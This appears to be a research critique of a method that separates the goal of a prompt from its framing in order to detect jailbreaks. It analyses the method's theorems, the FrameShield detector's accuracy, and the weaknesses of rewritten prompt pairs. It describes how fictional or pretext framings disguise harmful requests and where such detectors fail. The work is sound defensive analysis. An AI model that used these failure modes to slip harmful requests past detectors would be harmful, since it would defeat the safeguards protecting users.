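Each training batch contains only eight pairs, so each prompt has at most seven others to contrast with. The researchers combine the gradients of eight batches before each update, but this doesn't raise that number. The link between InfoNCE and the content-style theorem holds as the number goes to infinity.

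### What the propositions prove

Proposition 4.1 is about the dataset. It assumes finitely many goals and framings, each appearing in at least one pair of the right kind. Under these assumptions, the pairs contain all the information in the sample about how often each goal and each framing occurs, apart from their names. Suppose a collection has three prompts about picking locks and two about phishing, all in different framings. If we draw a line between the prompts in each goal pair, we get one connected group of three and one of two, so we can recover the counts from the list of pairs alone. The proof uses this method and doesn't involve activations or an encoder, so it can't show that training on the pairs separates anything.

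A supporting lemma gives the number of random prompts needed to include every goal and every framing. With 100 equally likely goals and 100 equally likely framings, 922 prompts are enough with probability at least 98%. But the coverage condition in the content-style theorem concerns combinations of goals and framings. There are 10,000 combinations, and 922 prompts include at most 922 of them.

Proposition 4.2 is about the trained heads. In the limit of infinite data and as the InfoNCE temperature $\tau$ goes to zero, it concludes that

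$$I(A;v_A)=H(A), \qquad I(B;v_B)=H(B),$$

where $A$ is the goal and $B$ the framing. The entropy $H(A)$ measures uncertainty about the goal, and the mutual information $I(A;v_A)$ measures how much of that uncertainty $v_A$ removes. So $v_A$ determines the goal completely.

That sounds like what a developer wants, but the raw activation has the same property. ReDAct computes $v_A$ from $\Phi$, and a computation can't add information about the goal, so

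$$H(A)=I(A;v_A)\le I(A;\Phi)\le H(A).$$

The conclusion therefore holds for the goal head only if it already holds for $\Phi$. It holds for $\Phi$ if a prompt's text determines its goal and the language model never gives two texts the same activation. A goal head that copied its input, including the framing, would also satisfy the equation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues define block-identifiability as having "all and only" the information about the content, and Proposition 4.2 establishes only the "all".

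Earlier work on images had shown that mutual information is a poor measure of a representation's quality. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) describes invertible encoders that all preserve the maximum possible information, yet a linear classifier does worse on some of their representations than on raw pixels. *InfoNCE is variational inference in a recognition parameterised model* (2021) explains that an invertible function can thoroughly entangle a representation without changing its mutual information with any other variable.

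Proposition C.2 is the one that seems to limit mixing between the heads. It bounds the measured leakage by

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{orth}}\le \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\lambda_{\text{orth}}}.$$

The total loss is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least $\lambda_{\text{orth}}\hat\Delta_{\text{orth}}$. With $\lambda_{\text{orth}}=0.5$, a total loss of 0.1 means leakage is at most 0.2.

The trouble is that this "leakage" is about angles. Let $m$ be any vector that describes the prompt, and let

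$$v_A=(m,0), \qquad v_B=(0,m).$$

The inner product is always zero, so the measured leakage is zero, even though the two heads contain the same information. The measure can also be positive when there is no leakage. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent coin flips with values 1 and −1, and set $v_A=(1,a)/\sqrt2$ and $v_B=(1,b)/\sqrt2$. Neither vector carries any information about the other, yet the average squared inner product is 0.5.

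Could the three losses together do what the propositions don't? In the limit that Proposition 4.2 considers, they can't. Give each goal its own unit vector $e_A$ and each framing its own unit vector $u_B$, with different goals perpendicular to each other and likewise for framings. If the heads have enough outputs, they could produce

$$v_A=\frac{(3e_A,\;u_B,\;0,\;0)}{\sqrt{10}}, \qquad v_B=\frac{(0,\;0,\;e_A,\;3u_B)}{\sqrt{10}}.$$

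Two prompts with the same goal and different framings have goal vectors with an inner product of 0.9. For two prompts with different goals, it is at most 0.1. Because the first number is larger, the goal head's InfoNCE loss goes to zero as $\tau$ goes to zero, and so does the framing head's. The two heads are perpendicular, so the orthogonality loss is zero. Farzam and colleagues assume that goal and framing account for everything in a prompt, so a flexible enough decoder can rebuild $\Phi$ exactly. The total loss therefore reaches its minimum even though both factors can be fully recovered from either head.

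At the paper's temperature of 0.1, with seven unrelated prompts for contrast, a goal head without any framing has a contrastive loss of about 0.0003, compared with 0.0009 for the mixed head above. This small difference is a weak incentive to remove the framing. The adversarial classifier may provide a stronger one, but none of the propositions covers that classifier.

### Two theorems that come closer

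The content-style theorem is the natural candidate for the missing guarantee, because it excludes style from the content output. One could apply it twice, treating the goal as content for the goal pairs and the framing as content for the framing pairs. Farzam and colleagues don't cite it, though they cite other work on recovering latent causes. Citing it wouldn't supply the guarantee, because ReDAct uses a different loss and Proposition 4.1 assumes finitely many goals and framings, while the theorem assumes continuous factors.

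*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) allows discrete factors and studies the same kinds of pairs. Translated to prompts, one of its theorems guarantees, under certain conditions, that training on pairs that share a goal gives a goal output that doesn't change when only the framing changes. The paper also proves that these pairs don't guarantee that the framing output stays the same when only the goal changes.

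In the counterexample, the goal is an angle and the framing is an independent random point, spread uniformly over a disc. A learned model could represent the framing by rotating this point by the goal angle. The rotated points are still spread uniformly over the disc, so the model generates goal pairs with exactly the right distribution, but its framing output depends on the goal.

Adding pairs that share a framing closes this gap, and GoalFrameBench contains both kinds of pairs. But Shu and colleagues' result, like the first version of the content-style theorem, requires a fitted model that generates pairs with the same distribution as the real ones. ReDAct never generates pairs or compares distributions, so the result doesn't apply to it.

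Models can still separate factors well without a guarantee. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, each with supervision that guaranteed only one of the two properties for one factor. The other property usually appeared as well. They attribute this to the models' built-in tendencies, since the supervision doesn't guarantee it. ReDAct might benefit from similar tendencies, which makes its measured separation more informative than its propositions.

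### How well the heads separate goal and framing

Farzam and colleagues measured separation with $\eta^2$, the share of the variation in a head's output that group averages account for. Calculating it for goals means grouping the prompts by goal, averaging the output within each group, and dividing the variation among these averages by the total variation. If every prompt with the same goal had the same output, $\eta^2$ would be 1.

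| Language model | Goal head: goal | Goal head: framing | Framing head: goal | Framing head: framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, main text | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, appendix | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The two sets of figures for Mistral-7B conflict, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the appendix figures, the framing head is no more closely associated with framing than with goals. For the other seven models, each head is more closely associated with its own factor, so ReDAct achieves some separation.

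The detector falls far short of what either theorem would guarantee. For Llama-3-8B, 63% of the variation in the goal head occurs among prompts with the same goal. Shu and colleagues' score compares the average squared distance between two outputs for the same goal with that between two random outputs. Except for how the vector's entries are pooled, this score is the same quantity as $\eta^2$, and their guarantee corresponds to $\eta^2 = 1$, meaning no variation among prompts with the same goal. The framing head is weaker than the goal head. Its $\eta^2$ for framing is never more than 0.09 above its $\eta^2$ for goals on any of the eight models.

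The cross-factor figures are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 combined each framing with only a limited number of goals, so a head that contained only information about the goal would still show some association with framing. Random vectors also have an $\eta^2$ above zero, because the averages of small groups fit some noise, and Farzam and colleagues don't report that baseline. An $\eta^2$ of 0.18 for the wrong factor therefore doesn't measure how much information the head contains about that factor. Retraining a head on prompts with shuffled goal labels would help set a baseline.

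They also trained ReDAct separately at different layers and found that the goal and framing signals peaked at different depths. From this they infer that language models process the two through distinct pathways. But $\eta^2$ depends on how well each head trained as well as on what the layer contains, and they suspect that ReDAct failed to converge properly at some layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

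### The case for leaving some leakage

Farzam and colleagues don't want complete separation, and part of their reasoning is sound. They point out that goals and framings don't combine freely in coherent prompts. If the two factors are dependent, and each head determines its own factor, then the outputs of the heads must be dependent as well:

$$I(v_A;v_B)\ge I(A;B).$$

An encoder with fully independent heads would have to lose information about at least one factor. The content-style theorem doesn't ask for independence either.

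They also argue that a large $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$ may spoil the reconstruction or suppress signals that come from the combination of goal and framing. A request to disable antivirus software might look ordinary in a plain question to a help desk but suspicious in an elaborate story about a friend's struggling business. A detector could use that combination, so an engineer who cares only about detection has a reason to tolerate some leakage. The experiments don't compare different values of $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$, though, so it is unclear whether leakage helps.

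Two factors can have orthogonal codes even if they are dependent. For example, a vector can encode the goal in its first half and the framing in its second half, however strongly the two are related. The paper's argument therefore fails at one step, where it concludes that the heads can never be perfectly orthogonal because goals and framings constrain each other.

### FrameShield

FrameShield starts from about 1,200 harmless GoalFrameBench prompts. Farzam and colleagues computed the average of their framing vectors and the directions in which those vectors vary. For a new prompt, FrameShield subtracts the average, expresses the result along these directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation among the harmless prompts. It then ignores the first $r$ directions, which account for 80% of the variance, and adds up the squares of the others:

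$$s=\sum_{i>r} z_i^2.$$

A prompt gets a high score if it departs from the harmless prompts in directions where they differ little from one another.

If the harmless framing vectors are roughly Gaussian, $s$ follows a chi-squared distribution, and the researchers put the threshold at its 95th percentile. With 20 directions left, harmless prompts would average a score of 20, and the threshold would be 31.4. The detector would then flag one harmless prompt in 20, even if real traffic resembles the reference prompts. The rate could be higher for harmless role-play. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports false-positive rates between 7% and 34% for four other detectors on harmless role-play prompts accompanied by images.

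One version, FrameShield-Last, uses the language model's final layer. The other, FrameShield-Crit, uses the layer that best separates 125 harmless from 125 harmful calibration prompts, so it needs some harmful examples.

Neither version of FrameShield has a component for recognising harmful goals. GoalFrameBench includes a harmful request to a film-script consultant about how a character cheats in online exams, and a harmless one, in much the same words, about how a character protects creative work from piracy. A score that depended only on framing would be nearly the same for both. If FrameShield separates harmful from harmless prompts, either their framings differ on average in the test data or the framing head contains information about goals. Neither explanation requires ReDAct to have identified harmfulness. The framework might support an argument for trusting a probe on the goal head,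 but Farzam and colleagues report no detector that uses that head.

FrameShield could still be useful. Language models already refuse many plainly worded harmful requests, so a detector that catches disguises would cover a different part of the problem.

### Detection results

The main comparison is with the detector from *JBShield* (2025), which checks activations for signs of toxic content and of jailbreaking. The first three numeric columns give accuracy on GoalFrameBench. For the last two, Farzam and colleagues built the reference set from some goal categories, such as fraud or cybersecurity, and tested on others.

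| Language model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit | Last, new categories | Crit, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
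| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

FrameShield-Crit beats JBShield on every model, and FrameShield-Last beats it on all but Llama-2-7B. FrameShield has an advantage because its reference prompts and ReDAct's training data come from the same collection as the test prompts. More fundamentally, no experiment applies the same anomaly detector to raw activations, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from separating goal and framing.

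On the original PAIR jailbreaks, the ranking of the detectors depends on the measure. For Mistral-7B, FrameShield-Last has an accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 score of 0.64, while JBShield has 0.88 for both. F1 combines recall, the share of jailbreaks caught, with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks. The two detectors' figures can't both use ordinary accuracy on the same set of prompts, because FrameShield's would require jailbreaks to make up at most about 16% of the set and JBShield's would require at least 40%. The figures are consistent if "accuracy" means recall, which also fits the figures for LlamaGuard, another detector in the comparison. In that case, about half of the prompts FrameShield flagged were harmless.

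Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield generalises to new goals automatically because it relies on framing, but accuracy on the new categories rises in only seven of the sixteen comparisons and falls in the other nine. The largest drop, from 0.94 to 0.65, is for FrameShield-Crit on Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure as described changes only the reference set, so ReDAct itself may have been trained on prompts from the "new" categories.

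If the framing head encoded only framing, and every category of goal came with the same mix of framings, new goals would make no difference beyond chance. The 29-point drop suggests that at least one of these conditions fails. Perhaps goal information in the framing head made the new harmless prompts look unusual, or perhaps GPT-4.1 tends to write cybersecurity requests as security tests and fraud requests as friends' dilemmas. Scoring the same new goals in framings from the reference set would help distinguish these explanations.

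## Do rewritten prompts change only the framing?

The content-style theorem requires the two prompts in a goal pair to have exactly the same goal, and everything else about them to differ at least some of the time. GoalFrameBench relies on GPT-4.1 to meet both requirements. Farzam and colleagues treat each prompt's goal and framing as known because they controlled the generation, but they know only what they asked GPT-4.1 to write. They also assume that goal and framing account for everything in a prompt, so its length and language must count as part of one or the other.

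Under the theorem, a feature counts as content or style depending on whether it changes between the two members of a pair, which is why von Kügelgen and colleagues urge caution in safety-critical work. Rewriting a prompt, like editing an image, can change more than intended, and it can also leave unchanged something that a detector should ignore.

### When a new framing changes the request

Suppose a prompt asks for a script that finds which computers on a network have a certain security flaw, and a rewrite adds that the network's owner has hired the sender to test it. Both prompts ask for the same script, but if the added claim is true, the second request is ordinary professional work. It is unclear whether the two prompts still share a goal.

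Whether rewritten prompts change only the framing depends on whether the user's stated reason counts as part of the framing or part of the goal. If it is part of the framing, a perfectly trained encoder must discard it. A probe on that encoder's output then gives the same score to someone who has lost their own house key and someone who wants to get into a neighbour's house while she is away. If the reason is part of the goal, these two prompts have different goals, and pairing them breaks the assumption that paired prompts have exactly the same content. A developer can choose either definition, but the labellers have to use the same one. If the encoder discards stated reasons and the labellers take them into account, no probe on the encoder's output can fully predict the labels.

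Farzam and colleagues treat the reason given for a request as framing, so in their account it can't make a harmful request harmless. But the OpenSafeIntent collection includes benign and malicious versions of the same task, and two such versions could count as a goal pair in their account yet still need opposite labels.

A good argument for ignoring stated reasons is that people can lie. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that using only content is optimal when style may change adversarially, and a jailbreaker can choose any framing. But they also point out that style can improve predictions when it correlates with the task. If most people who mention a security test are telling the truth, a detector that ignores the reason loses accuracy, because it flags them as often as people who openly say the network belongs to a stranger.

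Rewriting a request as fiction can also change the task. The film-script version of GoalFrameBench's exam-cheating request asks for a step-by-step process, so the answer could be as useful to a cheat as a plain guide. If it didn't ask for steps, a short montage would satisfy the request without helping anyone cheat. Whether the rewrite keeps the original goal may therefore depend on how much detail it asks for.

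### Whatever the rewrites leave alone

A small example shows what happens when rewrites change too little. Each prompt has three binary features: its goal (harmless or harmful), framing (plain or fictional) and length (short or long). The features are independent, and each value occurs half the time. To make a pair, we keep a prompt's goal and length and choose its framing again by tossing a coin.

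The encoder $e$ outputs a single bit. We can use the loss from Theorem 4.4, except that $H$ is now ordinary entropy in bits, because the output is discrete:

$$\mathcal{L}(e)=\mathbb{E}\,\big(e(x)-e(\tilde x)\big)^2-H(e(x)).$$

The first term is the share of pairs whose two outputs differ. One bit has an entropy of at most 1, so the loss can't go below −1.

| What the encoder outputs | Share of pairs that differ | Entropy | Loss |
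|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Framing | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Goal | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Length | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Whether goal and length have the same value | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An encoder that outputs the goal and one that outputs the length both reach the minimum loss, so the loss can't be used to choose between them. The encoder in the last row also reaches the minimum, although you can't learn anything about the goal from its output unless you know the length.

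The theorem still holds here, but its content is both the goal and the length. Encoding both takes two bits, and a developer who thinks only the goal is content will provide one bit. With two bits, the encoder can keep both features, but a probe on its output still has to pick the right one. If 90% of the harmful training prompts are long and 90% of the harmless ones are short, a probe that uses only length classifies 90% of them correctly, just as it could on raw activations, so the shortcut remains even with the pairs.

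Suppose GPT-4.1 accidentally changes the goal in 5% of the pairs and never changes the length. The loss of the encoder that outputs the goal rises to −0.95, while the loss of the one that outputs length stays at −1, so training favours length. To restore the tie, the rewrites would have to change the length in 5% of pairs too. Because the one-bit loss favours whichever feature changes less often, occasional changes to the goal are more likely to make training favour another feature when the other features hardly vary within pairs.

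A feature that is the same in every training prompt causes a different problem. If all the prompts are in English, recording the language doesn't help the encoder in training, but training also doesn't constrain what the encoder does with a French prompt. The same applies to GPT-4.1's writing style if GPT-4.1 writes every prompt. If a second model writes all the harmful prompts because GPT-4.1 refuses, writing style becomes part of the content and perfectly predicts which prompts are harmful.

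GoalFrameBench varies length somewhat, since it pairs bare statements of goals with much longer scenarios. But Farzam and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for new framings similar to those in the starting prompts, so any other pattern those prompts share probably carries over to the rewrites.

### What happened when people did the editing

Researchers working on text classifiers faced related problems before language models did the rewriting. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had people edit examples as little as possible to reverse the correct label, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. The unchanged words appear with both labels, so they do little to help a classifier trained on both versions predict the label. A goal pair uses the opposite design, in which the goal stays the same and everything else should change.

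Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why this can backfire. They use an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes two children eating pizza, and the second says the two children are eating something. An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If all the editors change the verb, the classifier sees "two" equally often with both labels and learns to ignore numbers, even though changing the number can also create a contradiction.

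Joshi and He work this out for a linear model with two kinds of features. Robust features keep their relationship with the label in new data, and spurious ones may not. In their setting the two kinds are equally informative during training. Let $a$ be the share of the robust signal that lies in the features people edit. From their definitions, one can work out the mean squared difference between the trained model's predictions and those of an ideal model that uses every robust feature and no spurious one:

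$$\text{with edited data: } \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}, \qquad \text{without it: } \frac16.$$

If the editors change every robust feature, $a=1$ and the error disappears. If they change features with only a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for a model trained without edits. Joshi and He put the break-even point at about $a=0.77$, but it is $a=0.5$ under these formulas. With either value, editing only a small part of the robust signal produces more error in this setting than making no edits.

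Their experiments with real sentences show the same pattern. They trained classifiers on 700 examples and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time, and compared them with classifiers trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. Training on edits that inserted words raised accuracy on new insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation.

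The edited data also strengthened an old shortcut, treating "no" or "not" as a sign of contradiction. Sentences with these words were already mostly contradictions, and the edits increased this imbalance. On sentences where a negation did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

Huang, Liu and Bowman reported a similarly disappointing result in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). Training a classifier on edited examples helped no more than training it on the same number of ordinary ones, and could make it less robust to deliberately difficult examples.

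Joshi and He found that increasing the number of edit types, while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, raised accuracy on a different dataset. For prompts, this suggests that a thousand rewrites of ten kinds may help more than ten thousand of one kind.

### How well language models edit

Language models now do much of the editing, which makes varied rewrites easy to produce, but they don't reliably leave the rest of the text unchanged. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only one attribute of a text, so that they could measure how that attribute affects the score from a reward model (a model that rates the quality of answers).

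In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should hardly affect the reward model's score. The researchers added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o rewrote these reviews to start with a consonant, as instructed, but also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. In a naive comparison, this increase would look like an effect of removing the opening vowel.

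They fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to restore the attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. Both rewrites lack typos, and the difference in score was close to zero. They prove that this method gives the right average effect if the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and if the effect of those changes on the score adds to the effect of everything else.

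The method is useful for measurement but would be a poor way to make training pairs. If both prompts in every pair have GPT-4o's tidy spelling, the encoder never learns to ignore spelling. It would learn this from pairs of an original and its rewrite, because the rewrite unintentionally changes the spelling too.

Some unintended changes affect the meaning. In another review, GPT-4o had to make the text start with a vowel, so it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When it reversed the edit, it wrote "My ex-girlfriend". The score barely moved, so a check based on scores would miss the error. A similar error in a prompt could turn a request about the user's own account into one about somebody else's.

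Editing a model's internal representations instead of its text can also change more than intended. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues in which an intervention on gender also changed the professions of characters in the generated text.

Even a perfect one-word edit changes more than the attribute. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a "compound treatment", because an attribute has to be expressed in particular words and a model may react to those words. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. These rates are too close for the first to be evidence of gender bias.

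The same comparison would be useful for a probe. If the probe's score changes when the framing changes, the developer should check how much it changes after a paraphrase that keeps the framing and alters about as many words. Yang and colleagues also found that comparing a model's probabilities is much more sensitive than counting changed answers, so it would be better to compare the probe's scores than its decisions to flag.

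In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) show what more careful editing can achieve. They trained six language models to tell attorneys from paralegals in short biographies where gender was strongly correlated with occupation, then tested them on biographies where the correlation was reversed. Average AUROC was 0.271, worse than guessing. Averaging each model's predictions over a male and a female version of each test biography raised it to 0.913, close to the 0.938 of models trained on balanced data.

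Claude Opus made those edits. It was told to change nothing else, not even awkward phrasing, and could declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet judged each result. The researchers then ran five automatic checks, one of which required the new word count to be between 0.75 and 1.30 times the old one, and discarded the edits that failed. This is encouraging evidence that imperfect edits can remove most of a known shortcut. But gender is an easy case because it mostly shows in names, pronouns and titles, while a framing can run through the whole prompt.

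Some of these precautions would be counterproductive for goal pairs. If an editor changes only the framing, everything else becomes content, including length, which a word limit helps keep the same within pairs. An instruction closer to "keep the goal and change everything else" would suit the theorem better. But it is harder to follow, because the more of a prompt an editor rewrites, the more likely the goal is to change too.

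### Building and checking better pairs

The pairing approach might still work. A developer could have several language models and some human writers write the prompts, deliberately varying length, language, spelling, grammar and tone. If every writer is given every kind of goal, a probe can't use any one writer's style as a proxy for harm.

Pairing two rewrites with each other also helps, if they come from different writers or instructions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that two altered copies of an image differ in everything that either alteration changed. If each rewrite has an independent 50% chance of getting a new length, 75% of pairs will contain at least one rewrite with a new length.

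The developer can then measure how much each feature varies within pairs. For a numerical feature $l$, such as the word count, one possible measure is

$$v=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,(l-\tilde l)^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(l)}.$$

$v$ is 0 if the feature never changes within a pair, and 1 if the two members differ in it as much as two randomly chosen prompts do. In the three-feature example, $v$ is 1 for framing and 0 for goal and length. If the rewrites drew a new length in 10% of pairs, $v$ for length would be 0.1. Features that the encoder should ignore need a $v$ well above 0, especially if they correlate with the harm label.

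Checking whether a rewrite keeps the same goal needs human judgement. Raters who don't know how a pair of prompts was made could say whether both ask for the same thing and, separately, whether a model should refuse both. The second question catches cases where a stated reason doesn't change the task but does change how the model should respond. A language model could do some of the screening. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) includes a prompt that asks the editing model to comment on whether its own edit created a contradiction. But a rewrite can be coherent and still ask for something else.

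The theorem requires that the goal never change, and sampling can't establish that. If raters check 500 random pairs and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%. At that rate, a collection with as many goal pairs as GoalFrameBench could still contain about 520 errors. Whether so few would matter depends on how much the other features vary.

Another difficulty is that $v$ covers only features that somebody thought to measure. To look for others, one can collect goal pairs from a source that had no part in the training data, such as people who write the same request independently. An encoder that relies on something the original rewrites always preserved would give similar outputs for the two prompts in an original pair, but noticeably different outputs for the two in a new pair. In the three-feature example, the encoder that outputs length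 gives the same output for both prompts in every original pair, but different outputs in half of the pairs whose lengths were chosen independently.

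## Independence and missing combinations

A set of goal pairs can vary in length, tone and language but still contain no harmful goal in a plain framing. Whether this missing combination matters depends on which of two conditions a theorem requires.

Independence means that knowing a prompt's goal doesn't help you predict its framing. Classical nonlinear independent component analysis and Lyu and colleagues' theorem both require it, and real prompts almost certainly violate it. For example, people who ask about locks mention lost keys more often than people who ask about tax.

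Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead require coverage, meaning that every combination of goal and framing must be possible, however rare. If 99% of harmful prompts are theatrical and 99% of harmless ones are plain, goal and framing are strongly dependent, but all four combinations occur, so coverage holds. If there are 100 goals and 100 framings, and every combination is equally likely except one that never occurs, goal and framing are almost independent, but coverage fails. The theorem therefore allows goals and framings to be correlated, as long as no combination is missing.

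Coverage matters because the proof only shows that the encoder's output stays the same when the style changes slightly. Extending this result to two very different framings of a goal requires a chain of small style changes connecting them, and every step must be a combination of goal and style that occurs.

### Two groups that never mix

Suppose the harmful goals in a dataset appear only in fictional and expert framings, and the harmless goals only in plain and polite ones. Half the prompts are harmful. To make a pair, we keep the goal and choose one of the two framings in its group at random. The encoder outputs one bit, and the loss is again the share of pairs whose outputs differ, minus the entropy of the output.

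An encoder that outputs whether the goal is harmful gives both members of every pair the same output and carries one bit, so its loss is −1, the lowest possible. But the same is true of an encoder that outputs whether the framing belongs to the fictional and expert group, because no pair ever leaves its group. Two further encoders do equally well:

| The encoder outputs 1 when | Loss | Harmful goal, plain framing | Harmless goal, fictional framing |
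|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is harmful | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| The framing is fictional or expert | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are true | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is true | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns show combinations that the dataset lacks. If a probe on the framing encoder treats 1 as harmful, it misses a plainly worded harmful request and flags a novelist's harmless one.

Labels don't help distinguish the four encoders in this dataset, because all four classify every training prompt correctly. In the earlier example, goal and prompt length varied independently, so labelled prompts could show which of them the label followed. A second output bit doesn't help here either, because goal group and framing group always coincide and together carry only one bit.

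Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, study the same problem in materials science, where researchers may have measured two chemical elements separately but never together. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the amounts of the two elements in a material. The models $g$ and $g+\lambda x_Ax_B$ make identical predictions for every material that lacks one of the elements, because the product is zero. Their predictions differ for every material that contains both. More data on materials that lack one of the elements can't determine $\lambda$.

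Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right here too, since they may all make the same mistake about the missing combinations. In Sevi and Laulainen's experiments, disagreement among models did not predict which pairs of elements would have large errors.

Nothing in the probe's training data favors using information about harm over the framing, even if the language model's activations represent plainly worded harmful requests as harmful. They may well do so, since the model's own training text surely includes such requests. Sevi and Laulainen tested a pretrained representation of materials and found that removing the labels for joint combinations worsened the ranking of materials for 90% of 30 element pairs. Comparable removals of other data did less damage.

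### Crossing goals with framings

Within a dataset, a simple fix is to put every goal in every framing and choose the new framing in each pair from all four. The framing group then differs in half of the pairs, so the framing encoder's loss rises to −0.5. The "both" and "either" encoders each have a loss of about −0.56. The goal encoder's loss stays at −1, which is now lower than that of every other encoder except a version that swaps 0 and 1.

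In practice, training can favour the framing if the crossed combinations are too rare. Suppose that 1% of the prompts for each goal use a framing from the other group, and that the rewrites follow the same proportions. The framing group then differs in about 2% of pairs, so the framing encoder's loss is −0.98. With the 5% rate of accidental goal changes from the earlier example, the goal encoder's loss is −0.95, so training favours the framing encoder. It would favour the goal encoder only if crossed prompts made up more than about 2.6% of the data.

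Some pairs also have to link different groups of framings. If the rewrites turn fiction only into expert advice, and plain requests only into polite ones, each pair stays within one group, so the group remains part of the content no matter how well the dataset as a whole mixes goals with framings.

In GoalFrameBench, Farzam and colleagues put harmless goals into framings taken from jailbreaks and included harmful goals among the bare statements. They also balanced the main groups of prompts before training. These steps should make the coarse problem in the table above much smaller, but most combinations of individual goals and framings are still missing.

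### Combinations that make no sense

Farzam and colleagues defend leakage on the grounds that many combinations of goal and framing are incoherent. If they are right, coverage fails, so the content-style theorem can't provide the guarantee missing from their own propositions.

How much this matters depends on why a combination is missing. If the pairs link all the framings in which a given goal appears, the first two steps of the proof still work for the combinations in the data, and the encoder's output depends only on the goal there. Even the framing encoder in the two-group example satisfies this, because the goal determines the framing group in that dataset. Problems arise only when the encoder receives a missing combination, so the gap would be harmless if nobody could ever write such a prompt.

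Some theories of generalisation account for missing combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which studies how language models recombine reasoning skills, allows the set of combinations that a model has to handle to exclude incompatible ones.

Incoherent prompts are still possible, however. Anybody can type a strange request, such as one for malware in the form of a lullaby, and a capable model may understand it well. Farzam and colleagues can set such prompts aside because they study fluent jailbreaks, but a company that runs a detector has to score every prompt it receives.

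### Learning from correlated factors

Experiments with images suggest that correlated factors in the training data do real damage to learned representations, but that a little supervision repairs much of it. For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, many on pictures in which two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle, were correlated. Most of the models learned without labels, by compressing and reconstructing pictures.

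These models tended to mix the correlated factors. The score for how hard size and angle are to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation. Träuble and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, a model that assumes independent factors must mix correlated ones if it fits the data perfectly.

Correcting the trained models with labels for just 100 pictures lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of pictures that differed in a single factor worked even better and often separated the factors perfectly. The pairs followed the correlation, so the method didn't rely on unusual combinations. This is encouraging for paired prompts.

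Träuble and colleagues also examined one model that had mixed size and angle. It could still reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination almost absent from its training data. Models can therefore generalise to missing combinations even without a guarantee that they will. But a model can reconstruct an unfamiliar picture without separating size from angle, whereas a harm probe has to respond to the goal and not the framing.

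### Weaker conditions on the data

Full coverage is not always necessary, but theorems that do without it assume more about how the factors combine. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that each factor makes a separate contribution to the observation:

$$x=f_1(c)+f_2(s).$$

For activations, the goal would contribute one vector and the framing another. The factors can then be dependent, and their combinations in the data can form almost any connected shape, provided that some technical conditions hold, one of which excludes discrete factors.

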